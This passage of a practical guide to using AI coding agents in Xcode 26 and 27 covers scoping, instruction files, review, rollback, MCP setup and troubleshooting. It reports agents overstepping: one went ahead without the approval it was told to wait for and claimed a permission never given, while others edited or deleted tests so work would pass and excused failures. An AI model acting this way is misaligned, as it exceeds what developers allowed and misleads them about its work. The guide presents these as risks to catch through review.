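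Developers still on Xcode 26 can use part of this. According to release notes quoted by 9to5Mac (2026), version 26.5 added queued messages and clarifying questions from agents. In older versions, the developer can write "propose a plan and wait for my approval", but the agent may not wait. In the forum thread *Xcode 26.4*, a developer reported that Claude Agent went ahead despite a clear instruction to ask first, and that its visible reasoning mentioned a permission the developer had never given.

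It's unclear how firmly plan mode prevents this. Apple calls it a "workflow skill", which suggests it relies at least partly on instructions to the model. The first few times you use plan mode, it's worth taking a moment to check that no files have changed before you approve the plan.

For a larger feature, Anthropic recommends having Claude interview the developer and write a specification. The most useful specifications name the files involved, state what is out of scope and end with a check of the whole feature. The developer then starts a new conversation to implement the specification, because Claude's performance declines as its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once, fills with old files, errors and abandoned attempts.

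For the same reason, Anthropic advises starting again after two failed attempts to correct the same problem, with a better prompt that includes what went wrong. Xcode doesn't display how full the context window is. Apple's engineers said each agent has a slash command that shows this, and usually a separate one for cost, so it's worth checking which of the two is displayed.

Developers can also pass a written plan from one model to another. Gubarenko reports in *WWDC26* that Apple's engineers suggested planning with a large cloud model before a train journey and using a local model on the way. The local model writes down its assumptions, and the larger one reviews them when the developer is back online.

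### Keeping an agent out of the rest of an app

Soon after Apple announced Xcode 26.3, Steve Troughton-Smith wrote in a post that Tsai quotes that Codex would work for half an hour, "touching and changing every file" in a project. He expected it to be fun for new projects but would not use it on his existing apps.

An existing app has users, stored data and behavior that somebody may depend on. A strange line of code might work around a fault on one old iPad, with no comment to explain it. An agent could replace it with tidier code that passes every test but brings back the fault. A change across 60 files is also much harder to review than a change across two.

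*A Month With OpenAI's Codex* (2026), on Troughton-Smith's site High Caffeine Content, describes how he instead started with new prototypes, using a short file on his coding style and a project template that treats compiler warnings as errors. He then gave Codex a ten-year-old copy of his game SameGame and asked for a complete conversion from Objective-C, Apple's older language, to Swift. Codex reduced 5,400 lines to 2,900. He wanted every file changed this time, and the current version of the game, which he had already rewritten in Swift, wasn't at risk.

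He was stricter with Coppice, a mind-mapping app of about 72,000 lines that he was preparing for the App Store. Codex wrote none of the app's code. He used Codex to find the source of difficult bugs in the data model and text layout, then fixed them himself. He had worked on the app for weeks but says he couldn't have found the right places in the code so quickly alone.

His approach to Coppice is the tightest limit on scope, and any developer can copy it with a prompt such as "Find the cause of this crash and don't edit anything". Developers can use inline annotations in Xcode 27 for small edits in a known place. The developer moves the pointer over a line number in the list of changes, clicks the `@` symbol and types a request. The agent receives the request with the file name and line. In Apple's workout session, an engineer used two annotations to add an animation to a chart and change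 the color of its line.

Naming the files in the prompt works well for most other tasks. If a task involves the whole app, a separate Git branch keeps the agent's changes out of the version that users have.

An agent can exceed a limit set in its prompt, and Xcode has no setting that excludes single files. Apple's engineers mentioned an early preview of a "managed security mode", which restricts an agent at the level of the file system. They presented it as an alternative to constant permission prompts and didn't describe using it to lock part of a project. The developer therefore has to check afterward. Running `git status --short` in Terminal lists every file that differs from the last commit, except those that Git ignores. If the prompt allowed two files and the list contains nine, the developer should find out why the other seven are there before reading the code.

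### Instructions that outlast a conversation

Some constraints apply to every task, and repeating them in each prompt is tedious. A project can contain an instruction file that an agent reads at the start of every conversation. Codex uses `AGENTS.md` and Claude uses `CLAUDE.md`. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests covering the project's layout, how to build and test it, coding conventions, things the agent must not do and what counts as finished. A short file for Landmarks might contain:

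```text
- Use Xcode's tools to read files, build and test.
- Keep network code out of the views.
- Ask before changing project settings, entitlements or packages.
- Never edit an existing test to make it pass. Report the failure.
- When you finish, list every changed file and explain why it changed.
```

The file should stay short. Anthropic advises deleting any line that isn't needed to prevent mistakes, because Claude starts to ignore instructions when there are too many. Troughton-Smith added a rule to his style file whenever Codex made a choice he disliked. That is a good way to start, but the file will eventually need pruning. Guidance for occasional work can go in a separate file. Crosley reports that Apple recommends putting glossaries and tone guidance in `TRANSLATION.md`, so that the agent loads them only when translating.

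A team that uses both Claude Agent and Codex can keep its rules in `AGENTS.md`. `CLAUDE.md` can import other files, so it should need only the line `@AGENTS.md`.

Other guidance goes in folders on the developer's Mac. Except for the first row and the plug-ins, the locations below are inside `~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/`.

| Guidance | Location | Does the Terminal version carry over? |
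|---|---|---|
| Project instructions | `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the project | Yes, it's the same file |
| Skills for Codex | `codex/skills` | No |
| Skills for Claude Agent | `ClaudeAgentConfig/skills` | No |
| Codex's default model and MCP servers | `codex/config.toml` | No |
| Claude Agent's configuration | `ClaudeAgentConfig` | No |
| Gemini's configuration | `gemini` | No |
| Plug-ins | Xcode > Settings > Intelligence > Plug-ins | Install them in Xcode |

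Jordan Morgan was briefly confused when his skills didn't appear in Xcode, which keeps its agent settings in separate folders. In Swiftjective-C's *Agentic Coding in Xcode 26.3 with Claude Code and Codex*, he recommends treating Xcode's Codex as a completely new installation. Codex found his skills after he copied them into Xcode's folder, and his `AGENTS.md` worked without changes. Settings in Xcode's folders don't affect an agent in Terminal either.

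Copies soon drift apart, and Morgan was already updating each skill in three places. Swift with Majid's *Agentic coding in Xcode* recommends symbolic links, which make one folder appear in two locations. For Codex, the command would be:

`ln -s ~/.codex/skills ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/codex/skills`

If Xcode's `skills` folder already exists, the developer should move it first, or the link will end up inside it.

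Skills are useful for knowledge that only some tasks need, such as how a team structures its animations. Decode's *Agentic Engineering on iOS* lists ready-made skills for SwiftUI, Swift Testing, accessibility and Apple's data frameworks. An agent treats a skill as instructions, so it makes sense to read one before installing it.

Morgan also uses an MCP server for Supabase, a database service, to look up a user's records while he works. He expected copying the server's entry into Xcode's `config.toml` to be enough, but he wasn't sure how to log in, because the normal login command runs in Terminal outside a Codex session. A server that needs no login is therefore easier to try first. A plug-in can install a server, skills and subagents together.

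These files only advise the model. Claude Code also has hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at fixed points and can, for example, block edits to a certain folder. Claude Agent uses the same harness and may support hooks, but Apple's instructions don't mention them. Treating warnings as errors, as Troughton-Smith does, works with any agent because the compiler applies the rule.

### What a build, a test and a preview prove

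Anthropic advises asking Claude for evidence, such as test results or a screenshot, instead of accepting its statement that the work is done. Each kind of evidence covers only part of a feature.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Successful build | The compiler accepts the code in the parts of the app that Xcode built | That the feature works, or that other parts such as a widget still build |
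| Passing tests | The code gives the expected results in the cases that ran | Untested cases, and whether the expected results are right |
| Matching preview | The screen looks right with that data on that device | Taps, saved choices, real data and other screen sizes |

The temperature picker could still be broken even if the project builds, the conversion function turns 20 °C into 68 °F, and the previews show each unit correctly. If the agent never connected the picker to the function, tapping it does nothing. To check, someone has to open the forecast, change the unit, quit the app and open it again. In Xcode 27 the agent can do this in the simulator, but for a feature this small the developer can do it just as quickly.

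An agent can also make excuses for a bad result. One of Apple's engineers was most nervous about what he called "cheating", in which an agent leaves a test failing and argues that it will pass in the finished app. He advised developers not to accept an excuse from a machine that they wouldn't accept from a coworker. Developers can also run the whole test suite in Xcode with Command-U before committing, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account.

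This matters more on long tasks, and the same engineers say an agent can now work alone for an hour or more. The developer who complained about Xcode 26.4 used to follow Claude's reasoning to see whether it was going wrong, but the new version showed the reasoning in boxes too small to read. Dividing the work into stages and committing after each one is a more dependable way to catch mistakes early.

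### What to inspect by hand

In Xcode 27, the artifacts pane beside the conversation shows each file the agent added or changed. The developer can view the changes from the latest message or from the whole conversation. Apple describes the pane as showing changes that Xcode makes using intelligence, so it may miss changes made by a terminal command or build script. It's safer to do the final review against the last commit, using the source control mode in Xcode's toolbar.

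Entitlements are worth reviewing first because they are short and have large effects. The temperature picker needs no new ones. If the entitlements file has changed anyway, the app may be requesting access to something like iCloud or the user's contacts. A new privacy description may also signal a request for access, such as to the camera.

Project settings are harder to read because Xcode stores many of them in a long file called `project.pbxproj`. Changing one number there can raise the minimum version of iOS and stop the app from updating on older iPhones. An agent might do this to get rid of an error about a new function. Other changes to look for are added packages, different signing settings and disabled warnings.

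Code that stores or deletes data needs the most careful review. Suppose a later task adds a required "notes" field to each saved landmark. The build succeeds, and the tests pass because they start with an empty database. But the records already on a customer's phone have no notes, and without a default value the app may be unable to open the database. To check for this, the developer can install the previous version in the simulator, save a few landmarks and install the new version over it. It's also worth searching the changes for code that prints personal data or sends it to a new address.

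Tests can be the most misleading part of a change. An agent that can't make the code return 68 may change the test to expect 52 instead. It can also disable or delete the test, or make it accept a wider range of answers. The number of passing tests might still go up if the agent adds a few easy ones. Reading the changes to existing tests before the new code is a quick way to catch these edits. The strong prompt makes this check simpler because it doesn't allow any changes to existing tests.

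### When reading turns into skimming

The developer Paul Haddad tried the agents in Xcode 26.3 on a test project and thought they were "pretty good". His main concern, apart from copyright, was how easy it became to trust the code. In a post that Tsai quotes, he says he started out reading the code line by line but found it hard not to skim after a few minutes.

Troughton-Smith says he read the code for the first few days, then decided that he gained nothing from reading it and "just trusted it". He had some reason to, because he was mostly converting his own apps and could compare the new versions with handwritten code. The first app he released this way was a game that collected no tracking data and that he didn't need to earn money from. Someone adding payments to a new app has no earlier version to compare it with, and a mistake could do more harm.

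Giving the agent smaller tasks probably helps the review most, because a developer can properly read 40 changed lines but usually not 400. The developer can also guess what should have changed in a file before opening it, which makes surprises easier to notice than when reading passively.

A developer can also have the agent quiz them on its work. One of Apple's engineers asks for a multiple-choice quiz about the new code after a big change. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* has a stricter version, in which Claude may not submit the work until the developer passes. A quiz shows whether the developer understands what the agent wrote, but it's less useful for finding mistakes, because an agent that misread the request will base the answers on the same misreading.

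A second agent can look for faults in the first agent's work. Anthropic suggests giving the reviewer only the changes and the requirements, without the reasoning behind the code. In Xcode, the developer could open a new conversation with Codex to review Claude's work. The prompt should ask only for faults that affect correctness or the stated requirements. A reviewer told to find problems will usually report some even when the code is sound, and fixing them all adds needless complexity. A person still needs to check the entitlements, stored data and old tests.

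### Accepting the changes or rolling them back

Xcode offers several ways to reverse an agent's work:

| Method | Best use |
|---|---|
| Undo Changes button | Removing the edits from the latest response |
| Asking the agent | Removing one part and keeping the rest |
| History | Returning to the state before an earlier prompt |
| Git | Returning to the last commit, or to one from last week |

The developer opens History from the More button above the transcript. Xcode lists the prompts in order beside a slider. Moving the slider up goes back through each prompt's changes in turn, but Xcode doesn't remove them from the files until the developer clicks Restore. Xcode keeps the removed changes, so the developer can bring them back.

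Asking the agent to undo its changes is convenient, but it produces more edits to check. Git is the most dependable choice if the agent ran terminal commands, because Anthropic warns that Claude Code's own checkpoints miss changes made that way, and Apple doesn't say whether History includes them. None of these methods can recall an email the app sent or restore a server record it deleted during testing.

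If the result is good, the commit message should give the reason for the change and any assumptions behind it. "Show both units; current weather follows the forecast" is more useful than "weather fixes". Agents can read the project's history, and one of Apple's engineers has traced bugs to a bad assumption made during unrelated work.

### Several agents at once

Xcode 27 can run several conversations in parallel, and its sidebar shows which ones need an answer. In the simplest use, an Apple engineer has one agent write code and opens another conversation only to ask about the code or an unfamiliar framework. The answers also make the later review easier.

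Two agents that edit the same copy of a project can interfere with each other. If one has only half finished a change, the other may find that its build fails and try to repair the unfinished code. Even tasks that look separate can overlap. In Apple's workout session, one agent was adding VoiceOver labels and another was translating the app. The labels also needed translating, so any added after the second agent had collected the app's text could have stayed in English. Finishing the labels before starting the translation would have avoided this risk.

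Anthropic's solution for Claude Code is a Git worktree, a second folder with its own branch of the same project. A developer can create one in Terminal and open it in another Xcode window:

`git worktree add ../Landmarks-units -b temperature-units`

Each agent then builds only its own changes, and the developer reviews each branch before merging it. The tests need to run again after the merge, because two branches that work separately can still fail when combined. If one branch renames a temperature function and the other adds a new call to the old name, Git may merge them without reporting a conflict, but the project won't build.

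## Using Xcode's tools from an agent outside it

An external agent, such as Claude Code in Terminal or the one in Cursor, uses Xcode's tools through mcpbridge. The developer registers mcpbridge with each agent, then approves the connection in Xcode.

### The path of a build request

The agent uses MCP messages, while Xcode uses XPC, Apple's system for communication between programs on the same device. According to Cursor, mcpbridge translates between the two.

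Suppose Claude Code is running in Terminal and has just edited the forecast screen in Landmarks. A build then goes through these steps:

1. The model outputs a request to call `BuildProject`.
2. Claude Code turns the request into an MCP message and passes it to mcpbridge, which it is already running in the background.
3. mcpbridge sends the request to Xcode over XPC.
4. Xcode builds the active scheme, the saved choice of which part of the project to build and how.
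5. Xcode returns the result over XPC, and mcpbridge converts it into an MCP reply.
6. Claude Code adds the reply to the conversation and calls the model again.

The message in step 2 looks roughly like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "BuildProject",
            "arguments": {"tabIdentifier": "windowtab1"}}}
```

The `tabIdentifier` tells Xcode which open project to build. If the build fails because of the misspelled forecast name from the earlier example, the reply might be as follows, with invented field names inside `structuredContent`:

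```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "result": {
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Build failed with 1 error ..."}],
  "structuredContent": {"errors": [{
    "file": "Landmarks/ForecastView.swift", "line": 42,
    "severity": "error",
    "message": "cannot find 'dailyForecast' in scope"}]}}}
```

Claude Code uses the matching `id` to pair the reply with its request.

mcpbridge waits until Xcode has finished, which can take more than a minute in a large project. If the agent reports a timeout, Xcode is usually still building, so it's better to look at the progress in Xcode than to have the agent start again.

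### Setting up Claude Code or Codex

The Mac needs macOS 26.2 or later, as it does for the built-in agents. The setup then takes a few minutes:

1. In Xcode, choose Xcode > Settings and select Intelligence. Under Model Context Protocol, turn on "Allow external agents to use Xcode tools".
2. Open the project in Xcode. An empty window isn't enough.
3. In Terminal, run `xcrun --find mcpbridge`, which should print a file path.
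4. Register mcpbridge with the agent, using one of the commands below.
5. Start the agent in the project's folder and send the test prompt below.
6. Allow the connection when Xcode asks.

For Claude Code, the command is:

`claude mcp add --transport stdio xcode -- xcrun mcpbridge`

For Codex, it is:

`codex mcp add xcode -- xcrun mcpbridge`

In both commands, `xcode` is only a label for the connection. The agent runs the command after the standalone `--` to start the bridge, and `xcrun` finds `mcpbridge` inside the copy of Xcode the Mac currently uses for command-line work. Running `codex mcp list` shows whether Codex has saved the registration.

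If step 3 produces an error, the Mac is probably set to use Apple's Command Line Tools, a smaller package without mcpbridge. Devin's guide gives two commands to fix this:

```text
sudo xcode-select -s /Applications/Xcode.app/Contents/Developer
sudo xcodebuild -runFirstLaunch
```

A good test prompt is "Use Xcode's tools to list the open projects, then build this one and report any errors. Don't change any files." It's worth checking the agent's output for a call to `BuildProject`, because an agent in Terminal can also run Apple's command-line build program and could report a successful build without connecting to Xcode.

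The approval dialog is easy to miss when Terminal covers the screen. According to Decode, the Xcode icon bounces in the Dock when an agent tries to connect, and the settings list recent connections. The dialog can also reappear after the developer has approved an agent. oozoofrog saw this especially after reconnecting, switching to another agent or repeating the setup, and wrote a small program called xcodecli to reduce these interruptions and deal with outdated registrations.

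### Setting up Cursor

Cursor needs the same switch in Xcode and a paid Cursor plan. The developer can add the server under Customize > MCPs, or put this in `~/.cursor/mcp.json`:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "xcode-tools": {
      "command": "xcrun",
      "args": ["mcpbridge"]
    }
  }
}
```

If the file already lists other servers, only the `xcode-tools` entry needs adding. Cursor's terminal agent shares this configuration, so it doesn't need separate registration.

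The project has to be open in both Xcode and Cursor. In Cursor's example session, the agent reads and edits code with Xcode's file tools, then builds the project, runs selected tests and captures a preview. The agent can also edit files directly, but it should create new ones with `XcodeWrite` so that they become part of the app. A line in the project's instructions such as "Create new source files with Xcode's tools" should get the agent to do this.

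### When several projects are open

The worktree from the previous section leaves two copies of Landmarks open in Xcode, and an agent has to build the one it is editing. In Xcode 26.3, it can call `XcodeListWindows` (later replaced by `XcodeListWorkspaces`) to find the right tab's identifier, then pass that identifier with its subsequent calls. The two projects have the same name, so the agent has to tell them apart by their folders.

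Vaughan instead says that mcpbridge connects to the project in the frontmost window. That may be how it looks with one project open, but relying on it during a long task would be risky because the developer could bring another window to the front.

If the agent edits `Landmarks-units` with its own file tools but builds the original `Landmarks`, the build will probably pass even if the edits are broken, because the original hasn't changed. You can prevent this by giving the project's full path in the prompt and telling the agent to stop if that project isn't open in Xcode. `AGENTS.md` is a poor place for the path because both worktrees contain the same file.

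Having two versions of Xcode installed can cause a similar problem. *Xcode MCP vs xcodebuild* (van der Lee, 2026) describes a first attempt to compare build speeds that failed because the MCP server was using Xcode 27.2 while the command-line program was using a beta of 27.3. The server's build log contains the compiler's path, which shows which Xcode ran the build. To choose a version for one agent without changing the version used in other Terminal windows, the developer can set the environment variable `DEVELOPER_DIR` in that agent's registration.

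### The missing field in early replies

Early users of Xcode 26.3 found that some external agents could connect to Xcode but rejected its replies. An MCP tool can publish an output schema, which describes the fields its results will contain. If it does, MCP requires each result to include those fields in `structuredContent`. Xcode's tools published schemas but omitted `structuredContent` and returned their results only as text.

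Claude Code and Codex accepted the text. Stricter agents checked the reply against the schema and reported an error, even when Xcode had completed the request. The two developers who got format errors with OpenCode probably ran into this.

Glama's *Xcode MCP Bridge Wrapper* describes a workaround, a wrapper program that runs between the agent and mcpbridge and repairs replies that lack the field. The developer registers the wrapper with the agent in place of `xcrun mcpbridge`.

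It isn't clear which version of Xcode fixed the fault. Cursor's current instructions cover Xcode 26.3 and later, use mcpbridge without a wrapper and don't list this error under troubleshooting. Apple may have fixed it before the final release of 26.3, or Cursor may have become less strict. The wrapper's continued existence isn't evidence either way, because some people still use old versions. Anyone who gets an error about missing structured content should update Xcode and the agent before trying the wrapper.

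### Working without the Xcode window

At first, all these tools worked only while Xcode was open. In August 2026, the fifth beta of Xcode 27 added a background service that provides them without the Xcode window. In *Headless Xcode* ("headless" means running without a window), Novichkov (2026) used this service with Claude Code to create a small reading list app, build it, capture its previews and try it in the simulator.

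The service is off by default, and turning it on requires an administrator account:

```text
sudo xcrun mcp-server enable
xcrun mcp-server start
xcrun mcp-server status
```

The last command shows whether the service is running and which projects it has open. The agent still connects through `xcrun mcpbridge`, so its registration doesn't change. In the build request above, the service takes the place of the running copy of Xcode.

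Novichkov saved the registration with `--scope project`, which makes Claude Code write it to the project's `.mcp.json` file. Colleagues who download the project get the registration too, but each must approve it on their own Mac.

The service requires two approvals. In the first, the developer allows the agent to use every tool the service offers. The dialog for Claude Code refers to "agents from Anthropic PBC" because the service checks the program's macOS code signature, which identifies its maker, instead of its name. A different program that calls itself Claude therefore shouldn't get access this way.

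The second approval is for a folder, and the service requests it when the agent first tries to open or create a project there. It covers every Xcode project in the folder and its subfolders, and it doesn't expire unless the developer chooses Allow for 24 Hours. Approving `Landmarks` therefore doesn't cover the `Landmarks-units` worktree beside it. Approving the worktree separately is safer than approving the folder that contains both, because the broader approval would also cover any other project in that folder, now or later.

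These approvals cover only what an agent does through Xcode, so Claude Code's own permissions still matter.

While the service is running, a hammer icon in the menu bar opens a window that lists approved agents, their activity and the open projects. The window's Quit button stops the service. `xcrun mcp-server status` also lists the approvals, with the identifier needed to revoke each one.

An administrator can turn off both approval prompts with one option:

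`sudo xcrun mcp-server enable --unsafe-always-allow-all-agents`

Despite its name, the option also removes the folder check. Any program on the Mac can then use Xcode's tools on any project it can reach. When an agent connects, the icon briefly expands into a badge, which is red in this mode and blue when the service uses individual approvals. The option might be acceptable on a temporary machine that contains one test project and no keys, but on a developer's everyday Mac, keeping the checks is worth answering the two prompts.

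The service remained available after the betas. Van der Lee used it in the Xcode 27.2 release candidate for the speed comparison published on 23 November, two months after Xcode 27's general release. It was probably in the September release too, but the short passages Tsai quotes from Apple's notes for that version don't mention it. Running `xcrun mcp-server status` shows whether a particular installation has it.

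The service also makes Xcode's tools more practical on a build server, a shared computer that builds and tests a team's code automatically. Cursor recommends its terminal agent for this kind of work, but with Xcode 26.3 someone had to keep the project open in Xcode on the server.

### Taking Apple's skills along

An external agent that connects to Xcode gets tools, but not necessarily Apple's instructions for using them. Translation is the clearest example. In Xcode 27, a built-in agent can translate all the text in an app, which developers usually keep in a file called a string catalog. *Using Xcode 27's localization skills over MCP* (Seelemann, 2026) describes an attempt to do the same with Claude Code in Terminal. The tool for reading the catalog came with an instruction to load Apple's `translation` skill first, but the MCP server didn't supply that skill.

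Telling the agent to ignore the requirement would work, but Seelemann advises against it. The skill explains how to find where the app uses each piece of text and how to keep terminology consistent. It also includes 56 style guides for languages and their variants. The German guide forbids adding a genitive "-s" to an Apple product name.

Apple's command for exporting skills, `xcrun agent skills export`, leaves out the translation skill. A different command prints the location of a plug-in that contains all of them, and Claude Code can load it directly:

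`claude --plugin-dir $(xcrun agent plugin path --plugin-format claude)`

This also sets up the connection to Xcode, so a developer with Xcode 27 doesn't have to register mcpbridge by hand. The command can produce versions for Codex and Gemini too.

The export command is still useful for a team that wants copies of the other skills in its project. Novichkov exported ten of them to `.claude/skills`, where Claude Code finds them automatically if it starts in the project's folder. The destination has to be a full path. To update the copies after an Xcode update, the developer has to add `--replace-existing`, because the command otherwise skips any that are already there.

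### Apple's server or XcodeBuildMCP

XcodeBuildMCP is an open-source alternative that the software company Sentry publishes on GitHub. It builds apps with `xcodebuild`, Apple's command-line build program, so Xcode has to be installed but doesn't have to be running. It could control simulators and physical devices before Apple's server could.

| | Apple's server in Xcode 26.3 | Apple's server in Xcode 27 | XcodeBuildMCP |
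|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 20 | 54 at general release | 82 in version 2.3.2 |
| Needs Xcode running | Yes, with the project open | Xcode or its background service | No |
| Builds and tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captures previews and searches Apple's documentation | Yes | Yes | Only through Apple's server |
| Controls the simulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs the app on a physical device | No | Yes | Yes |
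| Uses the debugger | No | Yes | Yes |

The rows on previews and the simulator are a better guide to what each server can do than the number of tools, because one server may use several tools for a job that the other handles with one. According to XcodeBuildMCP's design document, the project planned to pass Apple's tools on to the agent, including ones that Apple adds or renames later. An agent could then get both sets of tools from one server, though Apple's tools would still need Xcode and its approval.

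Apple's server is slightly faster than `xcodebuild`. Van der Lee measured both on a large project with about 200 separately built parts, using a script so that no model's response time affected the results. The last column gives the median difference between paired runs, which isn't the same as the difference between the two medians.

| Build | `xcodebuild` | Apple's server | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
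| From scratch, with an empty cache | 92.2 s | 82.8 s | 8.5 s |
| After an edit inside the app's code | 33.4 s | 24.6 s | 6.9 s |
| With nothing changed | 20.0 s | 13.2 s | 4.3 s |
| With a compile error | 31.6 s | 21.6 s | 4.1 s |

Apple's server saves a roughly fixed amount of time per build but doesn't compile any faster. An agent that builds ten times during a task would save about 40 to 90 seconds. These figures come from one project on one Mac, and van der Lee tested `xcodebuild` directly instead of through XcodeBuildMCP. They are a weak reason to change a setup that already works.

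Using the simulator through Apple's server can take many tokens. In *Xcode 27 MCP*, van der Lee (2026) compared it with RocketSim, a separate tool for working with the simulator, and found that Xcode 27.1 could use more tokens for the same navigation. Van der Lee makes and sells RocketSim, so the comparison isn't independent, but the finding is plausible because Apple's tools return a screenshot and a description of the screen after each action. For a long series of taps, a written interface test may use fewer tokens, since the agent can run it again without examining every screen.

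Xcode's MCP server also seems unable to control Instruments, Apple's program for finding slow code and memory leaks. In the August forum thread *Feature Request*, a developer wanted an agent to record a performance trace, fix the slow part and measure again. Someone replied that the server couldn't do this as far as they could tell, and mentioned third-party servers they hadn't tried. An Apple employee asked the developer to file a formal request.

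With Xcode 26, there is a good case for using both servers. XcodeBuildMCP can build the app, launch it in the simulator and debug it, while Apple's server supplies previews, documentation searches and short code experiments. The agent needs to know which one to use for building, because both can do it and van der Lee warns that switching between Apple's server and `xcodebuild` is expensive. Two lines in `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` would be enough:

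```text
- Build, test and run the app with XcodeBuildMCP.
- Use Xcode's own tools for previews, documentation and new source files.
```

With Xcode 27, most developers can start with Apple's server alone. XcodeBuildMCP is still useful for a team whose members have different versions of Xcode, since everyone can use the same build tools. It also suits a developer who wants to keep Xcode closed but can't turn on Apple's background service because their account lacks administrator rights.

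## Common faults and how to recognise them

Many faults in the built-in agents look alike at first, because Xcode can show the same short message for a failed login, an outdated agent or a problem at the model provider. If a second message appears, it is usually more informative. Trying the same account in Terminal also helps.

Apple lists some of these faults in its release notes, and its staff have acknowledged others on the developer forum. The rest come from individual reports, and the causes given in them are often guesses.

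### "Your request couldn't be completed"

This message can appear alone or with a second one. Except where noted below, the causes are inferences from posts on Apple's forum.

| Message | Likely cause | First thing to try | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "API Error: 401", "OAuth token has expired" | Claude's login has expired | Sign out of Claude Agent and in again | 26.4 to the 26.5 beta |
| "The data couldn't be read because it isn't in the correct format" | Xcode can't read Codex's reply | Update Codex and Xcode, or use an API key | 26.5, 26.6, 27 betas |
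| "The … model is not supported when using Codex with a ChatGPT account" | The login or the old agent can't use that model | Choose another model by name | 26.6 |
| "JSON-RPC global stream failed" | Xcode has lost contact with the agent's program | Restart Xcode and update the agent | Probably 26.4.1 |
| "Networking error" | Possibly a VPN or proxy | Try another network | 26.0.1, with the chat model |
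| No second message | The account lacks access, or the provider has a fault | Run the agent in Terminal | 26.3 |

In *Xcode 26.3 RC*, Claude Agent showed a developer as signed in but failed on the prompt "HI", even though Claude Code worked in Terminal with the same subscription. Someone else recommended an API key, which had worked for them after a free Claude account hadn't. Free accounts don't include Claude Code, so that person's problem was probably different from the developer's.

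The provider can also be at fault. One developer's Claude Agent stopped working on 19 February after a week of normal use, and the developer thought Anthropic was having problems around that date. It's worth checking the provider's status page before deleting anything.

### Claude Agent keeps signing out

In Xcode 26.4, Claude Agent could work for hours and then reject every prompt with a 401 error, while the settings still showed the account as signed in. Some developers lost the login overnight, and others lost it two or three times a day. The problem began in the third beta of 26.4 and persisted in 26.4.1 and the 26.5 beta.

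Logging in gives Xcode a temporary token, which it should renew in the background. An Apple engineer in *Xcode 26.4 rc* suspected that this renewal was failing, but said this was speculation, and suggested removing the account, restarting the Mac and adding the account again. A developer who did this and also deleted and reinstalled the agent got the error again after a day. Signing out and back in worked, but only until the next token expired.

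An outdated agent may have been the cause. Xcode installed Claude Agent 2.1.59 and later offered 2.1.81, but a developer in *Xcode 26.4 rc* found what looked like the fix in the notes for 2.1.84. Updating Xcode could also bring back an older agent. The 26.4.1 update put one developer's agent back to 2.1.59, according to *Claude Agent reverts to earlier version in Xcode 26.4.1*.

Switching between two versions of Xcode can cause the same error, as one developer found in *Xcode 26.4*. Signing in again after the switch should fix it.

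A developer on Apple's forum described another way to sign in with a Pro or Max subscription. Running `claude setup-token` in Terminal creates a token, which goes in Claude Agent's `settings.json`:

```json
{"env": {"CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN": "your-token"}}
```

The developer then chose "Authenticate with Configuration File" in the agent's settings. The fix was for an Intel Mac, but it may also prevent the repeated logouts, because Xcode no longer has to renew its own login. The file contains a working login in plain text, so it shouldn't go into a shared repository.

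Another fault left the Account row in Xcode 26 showing an endless spinner on the fifth beta of macOS 27. A developer in *Claude Agent stuck on loading spinner in Xcode 26 Intelligence settings* fixed it by signing out of Claude in Xcode and Safari, closing Safari's windows, quitting the Claude app and restarting the Mac. This fix comes from one person, but trying it does no harm.

### Codex stays "Not Signed In"

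In one sign-in fault, the browser shows "Signed in to Codex" but Xcode still shows "Not Signed In". *Xcode won't sign into ChatGPT Codex account anymore* (2026) dates the fault to 8 May, after an update to Codex 0.129.0. Developers reported it in Xcode 26.4.1, 26.5, 26.6 and the Xcode 27 betas. Intel Macs can show the same symptom for a different reason.

If Codex sign-in fails in Xcode but the same account works in Terminal, the subscription is probably fine. Apple's staff couldn't reproduce the fault at first, but they later wrote in *Xcode Codex sign-in fails after updating OpenAI component* that OpenAI had told them Codex needed a fix. That is stronger evidence of the cause than the users' theories.

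There are several things to try:

- **Update Xcode and Codex.** A reply in *Xcode/Codex*, on OpenAI's forum, mentions a report that sign-in works again in the stable version of Xcode 27. If it doesn't, the reply suggests "Sign In With a ChatGPT Device Code".
- **Clear the old login.** Apple suggested running `xcrun agent codex logout` in Terminal and signing in again. In *Codex integration just stopped working*, a developer tried this without success.
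- **Use an API key.** This worked for the developer who posted the accepted answer in *Codex Requests Failing in Xcode 26.5 and Xcode 27 Beta*, but OpenAI then charges for each token.
- **Reuse the login from Terminal.** This needs the configuration-file option in Codex's settings and the changes below.

For the last method, the developer adds these lines to Xcode's `codex/config.toml`:

```toml
cli_auth_credentials_store = "file"
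forced_login_method = "chatgpt"
```

The developer then links Xcode to the saved login and restarts Xcode:

`ln -s ~/.codex/auth.json ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/codex/auth.json`

The method works only if Codex in Terminal has already created `auth.json`. Signing out in one place may then sign the developer out in both.

Reports of a fix warrant some caution. One developer in the thread *Agents in Xcode* found that the final release of Xcode 26.5 fixed the problem, but many others still had it in that version. In another thread, a developer reported that Codex was working again, then noticed that the model setting had changed to GPT-5.5.

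### The built-in agents are missing

After upgrading to Xcode 26.6, some developers no longer saw Claude Agent or Codex in the Intelligence settings, although the chat models still worked. If the chat models are missing too, an employer may have turned off the whole coding assistant.

The most common advice for missing agents is to download them under Xcode > Settings > Components. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in macOS, may also need to be on. Apple's *macos 26 release notes* list this as a known issue for the coding assistant. A reply in *Xcode 26.6 no longer shows the built-in Agents (Codex / Claude Agent)* quotes a stricter note that it must be on before Xcode starts. The remedy is to turn it on in System Settings, then quit and reopen Xcode, but Apple Intelligence isn't available in every region.

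These steps don't explain every case. The developer who started the thread *Xcode 26.6 no longer shows the built-in Agents (Codex / Claude Agent)* reported that Apple Intelligence was already on and that both agents appeared in Xcode 26.5 on the same Mac. Another developer, with an M4 Pro, couldn't find them under Components in either Xcode 26.6 or the sixth beta of Xcode 27.

The first developer also reinstalled Xcode and deleted the whole `~/Library/Developer` folder, without success. Deleting that folder is risky because it can contain archived builds of released apps. The "Add an Agent…" button was still there, so adding an agent over ACP is a better temporary solution. Using an external agent is another option.

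### Outdated agents and rejected models

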